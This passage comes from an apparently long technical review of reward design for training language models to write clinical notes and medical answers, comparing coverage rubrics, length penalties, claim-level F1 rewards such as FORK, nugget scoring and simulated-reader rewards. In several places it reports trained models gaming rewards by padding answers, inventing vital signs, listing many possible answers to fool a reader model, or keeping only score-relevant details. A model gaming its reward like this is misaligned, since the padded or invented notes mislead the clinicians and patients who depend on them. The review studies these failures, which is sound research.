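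A general criterion such as "is accurate" leaves the grader to supply the facts. In a separate test with known correct and false answers, the team removed the criteria that checked specific facts. AUROC on the hardest cases fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Similarly, Lin found in the exam study that removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as graders had the official answer, but removing the official answer too made them more generous and much less consistent.

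The team tried two remedies. The first, adding criteria that named the type of error to look for, caught 90.6% of invented evidence but only 61.8% of treatment errors. The grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The second, searching the web for support for each claim, found about 78% of the errors in a sample where the rubric scores had tied, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

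Researchers inserted these errors deliberately, so models' own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The result still weakens the case for simply rebalancing rubrics. HealthBench puts far more weight on absence-based criteria than RubricHub does, and physicians wrote those criteria, yet most of the inserted errors did not lower the score.

### The same charge for relevant text

Under a plain coverage reward, including a useful statement that the rubric omits doesn't lower the score. With a length penalty, it lowers the score as much as padding of the same length. If the rubric for the man with the cough did not mention the blood test, including the order for it would only lower the score, as would including the appendix operation. A model trained on the adjusted score would have the same reason to drop either.

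Cruz and Rey-Blanco similarly argue that a flat length penalty may discourage padding, but that it also penalizes references, caveats and contraindications that apply to a particular patient. They suggest asking clinicians how quality changes with length, and exempting references and supplementary material from the penalty.

The first suggestion would base the length penalty on what readers want. The second would protect some useful text, but it would also give a model somewhere to add padding without penalty. Even a penalty set by clinicians would apply equally to every character. It could limit how much a model writes, but which statements were worth including would still depend on the rubric alone.

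## Rewards that count unnecessary sentences

Unlike a length penalty, a precision term could penalize the note about the man with the cough for mentioning the appendix operation but not the blood test, if the grader can tell which statements belong in the note. Researchers have tried checking whether each statement in a visit note is true to the conversation, and whether each sentence of an answer helps meet the rubric.

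### Checking a note against the conversation

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained a model to write visit notes from transcripts. They work at Oracle Health AI, which has an obvious use for such a model. Their reward came from *DocLens* (2023), a method that evaluates medical text one claim at a time:

1. Before training, GPT-4o reads each conversation and lists the separate facts in it. The team stores this list of reference claims.
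2. The model in training writes three notes for the conversation, and GPT-4o breaks each note into claims.
3. Recall is the share of the reference claims that the note supports. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.
4. The reward is ten times the F1 score (F-beta with β = 1), and GRPO makes the better notes more likely.

The experiment used 1,000 conversations, a fifth of them for testing, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Training raised precision from 0.844 to 0.899, recall from 0.646 to 0.692 and F1 from 0.732 to 0.782. On ACI-Bench, a set of visits the model had not trained on, F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.788. A variant that gave no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 reached nearly the same scores after two passes through the data instead of three.

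Jhaveri and colleagues don't report how long the notes were. GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, and more often chose the trained model's notes for both completeness and brevity. So this reward probably did not cause much padding, at least over such a short training run.

Checking claims against the conversation does prevent one serious fault, which is inventing facts. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained a note writer against a model that scored only how complete the documentation was. They first had a stronger model revise the scoring instructions after seeing eight graded notes. When those eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. The share ended at 1.0% when the eight came from a sample that favoured the unusual notes such training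 produces. A model, not a physician, counted the invented vital signs. In the scheme of Jhaveri and colleagues, an invented blood pressure would lower precision because nothing in the conversation supports it.

But any true claim passes that test. If the man with the cough mentions his new job, a line about the job doesn't lower precision. It may also raise recall, because GPT-4o drew the reference claims from the same conversation. A note that repeated the entire transcript would score close to 1 on both measures. The model's instructions call for correct and relevant facts, but the score doesn't measure relevance.

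Comparing the model's note with a reference note closes part of this gap, because whoever wrote the reference has already left things out. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) did this for a competition on writing notes directly from audio. The reward was an F1 score for the medical terms that the two notes shared. A term that wasn't in the reference note lowered precision even if the patient had said it.

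Their notes averaged 295 to 297 words, and precision (0.59) stayed above recall (0.54) in the larger system. They conclude that the precision term was enough to stop the model from listing plausible terms. The word count is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model had first learned to imitate the reference notes, and other leading teams' notes were about as long. Also, a model wrote the reference notes, so the reward could only be as selective as that model.

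In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model directly to select facts for Thai visit notes. They worked with physicians to define six levels of clinical significance, from facts that affect the diagnosis down to "Irrelevant", which includes repetition and administrative details. The model lists the facts in a conversation, labels each with a level and then writes the note. Training rewards it for finding the right facts and for labelling them correctly.

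The reward for the note itself still depends on completeness and support, as in Jhaveri and colleagues' work. The completeness score apparently counts facts at every level, so leaving out an "Irrelevant" one would lower the score. In a test on 50 visits, the extra rewards raised the share of supported statements from 84.8% to 87.1% compared with Jhaveri and colleagues' reward. Recall of facts in the top three levels barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.2%. Kalavantavanich and colleagues did not measure how many irrelevant facts reached the notes.

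### Sharing credit among sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, put relevance into the score itself. Their reward, called FORK, works with an ordinary rubric and gives a sentence credit only if it helps to meet a criterion:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence. It discards greetings, headings and transitions, so these cost nothing.
2. A grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. The weighted share of criteria met, which is the ordinary coverage reward, serves as recall.
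3. For each criterion met, the grader identifies the sentences responsible. They share one point of credit equally, so four sentences that serve the same criterion get 0.25 each. A sentence that serves several criteria adds up its shares.
4. The grader looks at the credits and sets a threshold for that answer. If the question calls for a list, many sentences may properly share one point, and the threshold should be low. The grader then rejects any sentence above the threshold that only repeats an earlier one.
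5. Separately, the grader checks each sentence for errors. One wrong claim is enough to fail the whole sentence.
6. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the F-beta score of precision and recall.

Suppose the rubric for the man with the cough has five equally weighted criteria: how long he has coughed, that the cough began after he started lisinopril, that the drug is the suspected cause, which drug replaced it, and his allergies. A draft note has six sentences, all true:

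| Sentence | Criteria it helps to meet | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He has had a dry cough for three weeks, starting two weeks after his first lisinopril. | Duration; onset after the drug | 2.00 |
| 2. Lisinopril is the likely cause. | Suspected cause (shared) | 0.50 |
| 3. Losartan replaces lisinopril. | New drug | 1.00 |
| 4. The cough is probably a side effect of lisinopril. | Suspected cause (shared) | 0.50 |
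| 5. He will have a blood test in two weeks. | None | 0.00 |
| 6. He had his appendix out in 1994. | None | 0.00 |

The note meets four of the five criteria, so recall is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.50, the first four sentences pass, but the grader rejects the fourth as a repeat of the second. Three of the six sentences remain, so precision is 0.50 and the reward is 0.62 (with β = 1). If the model drops sentences 4 and 6, precision rises to 0.75 and the reward to 0.77. A plain coverage reward would give both versions 0.80.

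The criteria's weights affect recall but not credit, so a sentence that meets a trivial criterion looks as necessary as one that meets an essential criterion.

### Results in medicine

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts, the same model and collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had used to show that coverage training made answers worse. They compared FORK with the standard coverage reward and several attempts to repair it:

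- OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds new criteria to the rubric during training.
- "Generic criteria" adds two criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and one that every claim be correct.
- "Heavier absence-based criteria" raises the weights of criteria about what an answer should avoid.
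- "Overall preference" replaces the coverage score with a judgement of whether the new answer is better than the base model's.
- "Sentence by sentence" keeps FORK's F1 formula but asks the grader directly whether each sentence is necessary, without sharing credit.

GPT-5.4 graded the results on 1,391 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's, without seeing a rubric:

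| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Generic criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| Sentence by sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 |
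| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the recall that coverage training had added, in answers less than half as long. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in win rate over the original reward as "from 10.6% to 68.0%", but 10.6% is the win rate for OnlineRubrics, and the standard reward's is 3.1%.

That 3.1% is itself an unusually low bar. The answers were about 60% longer than those in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-grader run. In one example, someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on coverage answers the question, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts answering again several times. The text breaks off mid-sentence, presumably at the 2,000-token limit.

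The base model is a fairer comparison. In GPT-5.4's ratings on seven-point scales, FORK raised completeness from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06, but conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49. Accuracy and relevance hardly changed, and the overall rating rose only from 4.94 to 5.20. A model trained with a version of FORK still answered the allergy question with five kinds of medicine and four further recommendations, including advice on indoor humidity.

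The pattern was similar elsewhere. On HealthBench's prompts, FORK won 74.1% of comparisons with the base model, against 7.1% for standard coverage. In science, where coverage training does less damage, a version of FORK won 61.5% against 38.6%.

### Why generic criteria and heavier weights did little

Adding a criterion against padding barely shortened the answers. The criterion passes or fails the whole answer, so a model that learns to drop nine of its ten needless sentences still fails and gets no reward for the improvement. The medical rubrics are also long, so two more criteria may have little effect on the total score.

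The sentence-by-sentence reward measures the same two qualities, necessity and correctness, but its win rate was 44.0% instead of 4.3%. Under that reward, removing one needless sentence raises the score a little, even if nine remain. The difference in win rates is the study's clearest evidence that counting sentences matters. The comparison is imperfect because precision also affects an F1 score far more than two criteria affect the score on a long rubric.

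*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had more success by adding one criterion for relevance, but it measured whether answers met physicians' criteria for a good decision. An answer can improve on that measure and still be far too long.

Raising the weights of absence-based criteria had even less effect on length. Ryu and colleagues told the grader to set these weights high enough that an answer that broke one of these criteria would lose at least as many points as it could gain by adding content. Such a weight could sometimes be several times the highest in the rubric. The rebalancing that Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed therefore also failed in a stronger test than the reweighting in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

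Most absence-based criteria name a particular fault, such as recommending a certain drug. Multiplying the weight of such a criterion doesn't penalize mentioning the appendix operation, which no criterion covers. The grader also had to classify a criterion as absence-based if any part of it forbade something, even when most of it asked for content. Raising its weight therefore also increased the reward for adding that content.

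OnlineRubrics is based on the idea that a rubric's author can't foresee everything. During training, a model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier one and turns the differences into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky. It therefore doesn't penalize an answer for adding that the substance formed is slightly soluble in acid, which is true but unnecessary, or reward another for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they consider useful.

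They also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list, then training on a partial list changes the model in a somewhat different direction, and the difference is limited:

difference between the two updates ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

S describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers the upper bound on the difference, but the actual difference may not shrink at every step. The argument also assumes that the new criteria belong on the true list.

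Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several general benchmarks. In the test by Ryu and colleagues, OnlineRubrics achieved the highest recall of any reward, but its answers were almost as long as those from standard coverage. Under its instructions, new criteria should have positive weights, and a longer list gives the model more to guess at. Adding criteria for what an answer should contain does little to keep out unnecessary sentences.

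The effects on RubricHub's own absence-based criteria were similar. The base model met 40.4% of them. Standard coverage lowered that share to 37.2%, OnlineRubrics to 36.9% and the generic criteria to 34.0%. FORK with β = 1.25 raised it to 42.9% and met nearly as many presence-based criteria as standard coverage did.

### Judging the whole answer at once

The overall preference reward performed almost as well as FORK and is much simpler. The grader reads the rubric, the new answer and the base model's answer, then picks the better answer based on coverage, correctness and necessity. The new answer earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

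Its win rate was only 2.6 points below FORK's, with answers of about the same length. But its recall rose only 4.9 points over the base model's, compared with 9.9 for FORK. This is probably because an answer's reward can't exceed 1, so once most of the model's attempts beat the base model's answer, covering another criterion brings no further reward. Comparing new answers with a stronger model's might raise recall, but Ryu and colleagues compared them only with the base model's.

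This reward also had an advantage in the test because it trains a model to win nearly the same comparison that the win rate measures. Both comparisons use the same opponent but different graders.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some independent support for judging answers as a whole. When the grader scored the entire list at once instead of adding up separate criteria, the model recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than with grouped criteria. A developer who cares mainly about which answer people prefer may not need FORK's extra steps, but one who also needs the answer to include particular facts, as in a clinical note, has more reason to use them.

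### Balancing recall and precision

Ryu and colleagues also varied how FORK combines its two halves:

| Combination | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| F-beta, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F-beta, β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

When the reward is a simple average of precision and recall, a model can make up for low recall with high precision, for instance by writing a few safe sentences. Recall fell accordingly. Although this model was rewarded for the average, its average was lower (40.8) than that of the model trained with β = 1 (42.9).

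Increasing β to 1.25 gave about the same recall as standard coverage (35.8% against 35.7%), with nearly twice the precision and less than half the length. On these figures, β = 1.25 is a better choice than β = 1 for someone who wants completeness. Increasing β to 2 lowered precision by more than five points and left recall about the same, although it should have raised recall further. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

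### How far to trust the graders

FORK depends on a model's judgement at almost every step. Ryu and colleagues chose their training grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 answers. The grader's correlation with that verdict was only 0.534 on whether a sentence was necessary, compared with 0.703 on factual correctness and 0.853 on which of two answers was preferable.

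The low figure is the reason for the credit system, which replaces the vague question of whether a sentence is necessary with the more specific question of which criteria it meets. The study reports good agreement on whether criteria are met (0.719) and where to set the threshold (0.760). It gives no agreement figure for matching sentences to criteria, though an error there can cause a needed sentence to be counted as padding.

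An experiment by Ryu and colleagues indirectly checks the matching. They took 40 answers with 723 sentences in total and deleted sentences step by step, starting with those the credit system marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When the grader's direct judgments of necessity set the order instead, recall declined from early on.

The test shows that the system can find sentences that don't affect the rubric score, but it can't show whether readers would miss them, because it uses the same rubric that determined the credits.

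The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main test used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favour a short, accurate answer over a long one with several errors. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical comparison with instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. Ryu and colleagues take this as a sign that their result is robust.

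But the win rate of another reward, a variant of FORK, changed far more. It rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, higher than FORK's with β = 1. This variant used precision criteria that a model had written for each prompt before training, and its answers averaged 6,748 characters. The second comparison left out the coverage rewards because they had done so badly in the first. Since the variant's win rate rose by 68 points, it would be worth knowing how the coverage rewards would have done. FORK did well with both judges, but how much better its answers are than longer ones depends on how heavily the judge penalizes length.

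All of this evidence comes from one model with seven billion parameters, and no doctor read the answers. A stronger model might pad less to begin with, or it might get around the sentence count more effectively, for example by writing longer sentences. When Ryu and colleagues changed the unit in the sentence-by-sentence reward from sentences to lines, answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters. A line can hold several sentences, so the reward evidently did less to keep each line short.

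### Important points that the rubric omits

FORK's most serious weakness is that it uses the same list to decide both what is missing and what is unnecessary. The grader's instructions state that a sentence with no credit is "never necessary". In the worked example, the blood test has no credit because the rubric's author didn't think of it. Once the model has dropped the repeated sentence and the appendix operation, it can raise the reward from 0.77 to 0.89 by also dropping the blood test.

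The problem is more serious with the limewater question, because FORK would train a model towards the worse answer. The answer that Rezaei and colleagues prefer has two sentences. The second makes the useful point about carbon dioxide but meets no criterion, so precision is 0.50 and the reward is 0.67. The other answer includes a needless detail about acid in the same sentence that earns the credit, so its precision and reward are both 1.00.

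Ryu and colleagues evidently know that unlisted points can matter, because for another of their variants they tell the grader that sentences without credit may include "relevant points the rubric did not ask for". FORK has no such exception.

Superfluous criteria cause the opposite error, in which unnecessary sentences count as necessary. For example, many of RubricHub's rubrics reward a reminder to consult a doctor, so the reminder earns full credit.

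It is hard to tell from the results how often FORK removes something important. Its recall and precision scores both rely on the rubric, so they would not reflect the loss of important content that the rubric leaves out. GPT-5.4, rating without a rubric, scored the model's answers higher for completeness than the base model's, which suggests that the model did not cut too much from its answers. But the base model's answers were shorter.

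Tests with other people's criteria are more informative. On RubricHub's own test prompts, FORK kept about 76% of standard coverage's recall gain over the base model in both medicine and science. If FORK mainly dropped points that its training rubrics had left out, it should have kept less of the gain on other people's criteria. It kept 94% in medicine, on HealthBench, but only 66% in science, on ResearchQA. The medical result is reassuring, but the science result fits the objection. Because the tests use different prompts, neither result shows what happened to the unlisted points in a particular answer.

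The danger probably grows as rubrics get shorter. Most useful sentences will match at least one of thirty criteria, but with lists as short as those in HealthBench's clinician set, FORK would treat nearly everything in a good answer as padding. OnlineRubrics could help by adding missing criteria before FORK counts the sentences, but Ryu and colleagues tested the two methods only against each other.

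In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead give partial credit for accurate claims that the reference omits. They train models to describe videos and treat the reference description as incomplete. A claim earns full credit towards precision if it matches the reference, half if only the video supports it, and none if it is false.

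Unlisted claims can also count towards recall, but only up to the number of reference claims still missing. Without that cap, the model learned to add correct but redundant details. Gao and colleagues also penalise length, so they evidently didn't expect half credit alone to control it.

Giving the blood test half credit would raise the precision of the clinic note that includes it from 0.75 to 0.875. Dropping the test would still increase the reward, but by less. The appendix operation would also get half credit, because it too is true and not on the list.

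## Other ways to reward relevance, compared on one note

FORK lowers the reward for a useful sentence that no criterion covers, and a length penalty treats useful and useless text the same. Researchers have also tried to keep text relevant by limiting its length, ranking the facts it should contain, testing what a reader gets from it, and learning from experts' edits.

### A fixed amount of space

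Summarization contests scored software by recall for years without rewarding long summaries, because every entry had the same length limit. The best known were the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. Their target lengths ranged from about 10 to 400 words between 2001 and 2003. In 2004, NIST limited the human-written summaries of groups of news articles to 665 bytes, or about 100 words, and truncated the entries before scoring them. In 2005, it cut every entry at 250 words, according to NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* (2005).

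Chin-Yew Lin, in *ROUGE*, describes the scoring software. Its basic measure is the share of the word sequences in human-written summaries that also appear in the entry:

ROUGE-N = sequences of N words that match / all sequences of N words in the human summaries

Some versions of ROUGE combine recall with precision in an F-beta score, but DUC set β so high that only recall counted. The DUC contests therefore used something close to a coverage reward within a space limit. Because summaries were cut off at that limit, writers also had a reason to put the important facts first.

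ROUGE also includes a simple measure of importance. When there are several human summaries, a word sequence counts for more if it appears in more of them.

A score based on matching words can rate a false summary as highly as a true one. If the human summary is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score for matching two-word sequences, because each shares only "the gunman" with the original. A grader that judges meaning would avoid that mistake, but the length limit has two other weaknesses. The limit doesn't penalize padding until the space is full, so a model with three things to report can still fill the page. Someone also has to choose the limit, and a length that suits a night in hospital for a broken wrist would be too short for six weeks in intensive care.

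### Vital facts and an allowance of space

In a pilot for NIST's TREC question-answering contests, systems answered questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" with lists of text fragments. Voorhees describes the scoring in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*.

Human assessors listed the facts, or "nuggets", that an answer might contain, and marked as vital those that a good answer had to include. The others were acceptable but optional. Recall counted only the vital facts.

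Precision was harder, because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each listed fact in an answer, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its total allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer answer:

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

The final score was F-beta with β = 5. Unlike a flat length penalty, this formula lets an answer grow without losing precision as long as it keeps adding listed facts.

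The scoring seemed to work in the pilot, which compared eight sets of answers to 25 questions. Two assessors, each with their own list of facts, produced the same ranking except for two systems with nearly equal scores. Changing β affected the ranking more. Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary. At lower values, a terse system whose answers averaged 165 characters rose from fourth place to first, and the wordiest, whose answers averaged 1,237, fell from sixth to last.

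The allowance leaves room for padding. In one sample answer about the actor Christopher Reeve, two of the five fragments, including "the name attraction", contained no listed fact. The answer's precision was still 1, because it was about 170 characters long and its three listed facts gave it an allowance of 300. A model could also exploit the optional facts. Stating an optional fact in 30 characters adds 100 to the allowance, which leaves 70 characters for anything else.

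Newer versions replace the assessors with language models. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which uses a model to write the facts, label each "vital" or "okay" and check answers for them. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports its use in a contest for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses the same tool to study whether answers get the important facts right. The scores it describes are weighted forms of recall, so a developer using one as a reward would still have to add a limit or an allowance.

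Two labels are also a coarse scale. A cautious assessor might apply "vital" both to a pending test result that could change a patient's treatment and to the name of the ward. *All Claims Are Equal* mentions earlier work by Lin and Demner-Fushman that graded importance by combining several assessors' labels. The resulting scale is finer, but it measures how many assessors consider a fact important, not how much harm missing it would cause.

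### What a reader can answer

A more direct approach is to give someone the text and see what they learn from it. Paying people to read every draft during training would be too expensive, so researchers usually use a second model as the reader. But a model can read a long text in full, so padding hardly affects how much it learns unless the developer limits the text's length or how much the model can read.

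*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) limits the length of the text. A model reads a scientific paper in chunks of 500 tokens and updates a summary of at most 500 tokens after each chunk. In the test, a second model answers multiple-choice questions about the paper from the final summary alone. The second model earns one point for a correct answer, gets nothing for choosing "Insufficient information", and loses a third of a point for a wrong answer, so guessing blindly among the four possible answers averages zero.

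On 338 papers, summaries from the untrained model earned 31.3% of the points. Training on the final task alone raised that to 54.4%. The full method reached 66.4% by adding two rewards after each chunk, one for making the correct answers more predictable and one for staying close to the text just read.

A version trained only on those two added rewards put more supported claims into its summaries than the full method did (63.4 against 54.0), but earned only 50.3% of the points. So a summary can fit more supported claims into the same space and still be less useful to its reader.

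Another approach is to limit how much a simulated reader can remember. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a pupil who can keep only about four statements from a text and must answer from those. The same method could simulate a doctor who remembers four things from a discharge note, though nobody has shown that four is the right number for doctors.

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, compared a simulated reader with real ones. They had 30 science and engineering undergraduates answer questions before and after reading about research, and measured the improvement:

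normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Students took 168 seconds on average to read a news article and 92 to read the abstract of a research paper, but learned about as much from either. A score based only on learning would be nearly the same for both. If readers' time matters, as it does in a clinic, the test has to limit reading time.

A model told to answer like a student was right far too often and never answered "I do not know". Soós and colleagues had it write a short memory of the article, answer only from that memory, and consider "I do not know" as an answer. Its overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers then resembled the students', but its estimates of how much people would learn still correlated only weakly (0.26) with how much they actually learned.

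They used the simulated reader to select training articles for a news-writing model. In a test with real readers, normalized gain was 0.777 for the new model's articles and 0.719 for those of a rival system built on the same base model. The unadjusted gain was almost the same for both (0.457 and 0.446). The new model was not compared with one trained on unselected articles, so the improvement may come partly from the training itself rather than the selection.

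### What a reader decides

A reader can answer questions about a text correctly and still make the wrong decision, so some researchers base the reward on the decision instead. *RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to summarize hospital discharge notes for a second model that predicts readmission or future medication, and gives a summary a higher reward when the prediction is better.

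The predictor also receives the patient's coded diagnoses, procedures and drugs, so a summary gains little by repeating them. The "total mix" in the legal test of materiality has a similar effect.

The improvement was modest. On the larger of two datasets, the predictor ranked a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted 72.5% of the time with these summaries, compared with 70.8% with ordinary AI summaries and 69.1% with the raw notes. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues did not analyse how summary length affected the results. Their reward also measures relevance only to the outcome they chose. A pending blood culture could matter a great deal to the patient's doctor without helping to predict readmission.

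*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward more closely on human readers' decisions. It trained a simulator on about 21,000 decisions that people made after reading a text with an explanation, and used the simulator to compute the reward. People often disagreed about the same text and explanation, so always predicting the majority's choice would have been right only 72.9% of the time. Collecting thousands of doctors' decisions about discharge notes would be expensive, and doctors would probably disagree too.

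### How a model can game a reader

*Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for shortening meeting transcripts so that a second model could still answer questions about them. The first model learned to list many possible answers instead of summarizing what people had said. The equivalent in a discharge note would be naming every infection the patient might have had. Zakazov and colleagues then instead rewarded the first model for helping the second reproduce a summary of the full transcript.

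A model may also keep only the information that affects its score. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded summaries of people's activity for making those people's later actions easier to predict. The summaries kept the decisive details but left out subtler information that changed the predictions only a little. A summary that works well for one decision may therefore be of little use for another.

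Jeong and colleagues warn of a third problem, that a model may invent plausible text that points the reader to the right answer. Their evidence is mixed. In simulated conversations, removing the reward for staying close to the source raised the share of contradicted or invented claims from 4.3% to 6.5%. With scientific papers, removing it lowered that share from 1.1% to 0.6%.

Rewarding reconstruction has a weakness closer to that of a coverage reward. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's past work so that hidden parts of it can be reconstructed from the summary. A judge scores the reconstruction for recall and precision, but a summary that copies nearly everything does well on both, so *SUMONE* adds a length penalty. Precision discourages padding only if the judge measures it on the text people will read, rather than on a reconstruction made from that text.

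### What experts delete or prefer

Experts' edits can be misleading, though they seem an easier way to collect the same information because doctors already correct AI drafts. *Actionable Feedback* reports that in a sample of 30,000 visits recorded by a commercial AI scribe, more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the software's input did not support. The doctor may have added a test result that the scribe never received, and a model that imitates such an edit learns to supply results it has not seen.

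The study tested this on summaries of hospital stays. Real edits were not publicly available, so GPT-5.5 simulated them by revising short AI drafts to match what the clinicians had written. Three small models then learned to imitate the revised versions. Their summaries included more of what the clinicians had recorded, but also more unsupported statements. One model's average accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this drop.

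The same model's summaries also got longer, from an average of 109 words before training to 220 afterwards, even without the unsupported edits. The drafts had been much shorter than the clinicians' own summaries, so many of the edits added missing facts. Learning from edits moves a model towards the length its editors prefer, which is an improvement only if the editors write good notes.

Removing edits that reflect personal taste reduced the average length to 177 words. But the software's classification of those edits matched that of a panel of nurse practitioners in only 13 of 25 cases, and the panel was unanimous in 16 of the 25.

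A developer could also reward a model directly for each sentence that remains after editing. The easiest way to game that reward would be to write sentences that seem too harmless to bother deleting, such as "The patient tolerated breakfast well."

Preferences are easier to collect than edits because an expert only has to choose between two drafts. But people may prefer a text for reasons unrelated to what they learn from it. In the study by Soós and colleagues, readers chose the new model's articles in 87% of comparisons, although the unadjusted gain in knowledge from those articles was only 0.011 higher. None of the automatic measures tested in the study, including ROUGE and a model's ratings of completeness and relevance, correlated above 0.30 with what people learned.

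### Three drafts of one discharge note

An invented case makes the differences between these scores easier to see. A 71-year-old woman is going home after treatment for pneumonia, and her family doctor will see her in a week. The doctor needs ten facts:

- the diagnosis
- the antibiotic
- the last day of the antibiotic
- a blood pressure drug that the hospital stopped
- a kidney test to repeat
- a chest X-ray due in six weeks
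- a rash after penicillin
- her oxygen level on leaving
- the home nurse's visits
- a blood culture whose result is still pending

Draft A has 40 sentences. Ten of them give the ten facts, and the rest report normal results and daily observations. Draft B has 12 sentences, nine of them necessary, and gives eight facts. It omits the blood culture and the home nurse. Draft C has five sentences, each giving one fact, and it includes the blood culture.

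Suppose each sentence has 100 characters and the facts are scattered at random. In the left half of the table, all ten facts count equally. In the right half, the blood culture counts five times as much as any other fact, so the ten facts are worth 14 points in total. The best draft in each half is in bold.

| Score | A | B | C | A (culture × 5) | B (culture × 5) | C (culture × 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
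| Coverage | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Coverage, lower length price | **0.941** | 0.824 | 0.544 | **0.941** | 0.595 | 0.687 |
| Coverage, higher length price | 0.843 | **0.863** | 0.618 | **0.843** | 0.634 | 0.760 |
| Coverage, cut after 6 sentences | 0.15 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.15 | 0.29 | **0.64** |
| TREC allowance, β = 5 | **0.90** | 0.79 | 0.51 | **0.90** | 0.57 | 0.65 |
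| F1 on necessary sentences | 0.40 | **0.77** | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.65 | **0.78** |
| Points learned from 15 sentences | 3.75 | **8** | 5 | 5.25 | 8 | **9** |

The two length penalties are the ones HealthBench uses for its clinician set and its hard set. Six sentences is roughly the DUC limit of 665 bytes. In the TREC row, length excludes spaces and every fact counts as vital. F1 counts necessary sentences the same way FORK does. The last row is an average for a doctor who takes in 15 randomly chosen sentences, or the whole note if it is shorter.

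With equal weights, each draft ranks first under at least one score. Draft A ranks first where the length penalty is low, and B ranks first under the higher length penalty, F1 and the hurried-reader test. C ranks first only if the note has to fit in six sentences. If the limit were twelve sentences, B would rank first there too, with 0.80 against 0.50 for C and 0.30 for A.

With equal weights, B beats C in every row except the one with the six-sentence cut. With the extra weight on the blood culture, C beats B in every row, even though the drafts and formulas are the same. Under F1, C overtakes B once the culture counts about two and a half times as much as an ordinary fact.

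The extra weight also changes the best draft from B to A, because B now loses more for its omission than A does for its 30 needless sentences. But a doctor who takes in 15 of A's 40 sentences at random has only a 37.5% chance of seeing the culture. This is a limit of the length penalty: it lowers A's score for length but still gives A full credit for a fact that the doctor will probably miss.

### Where the weights come from

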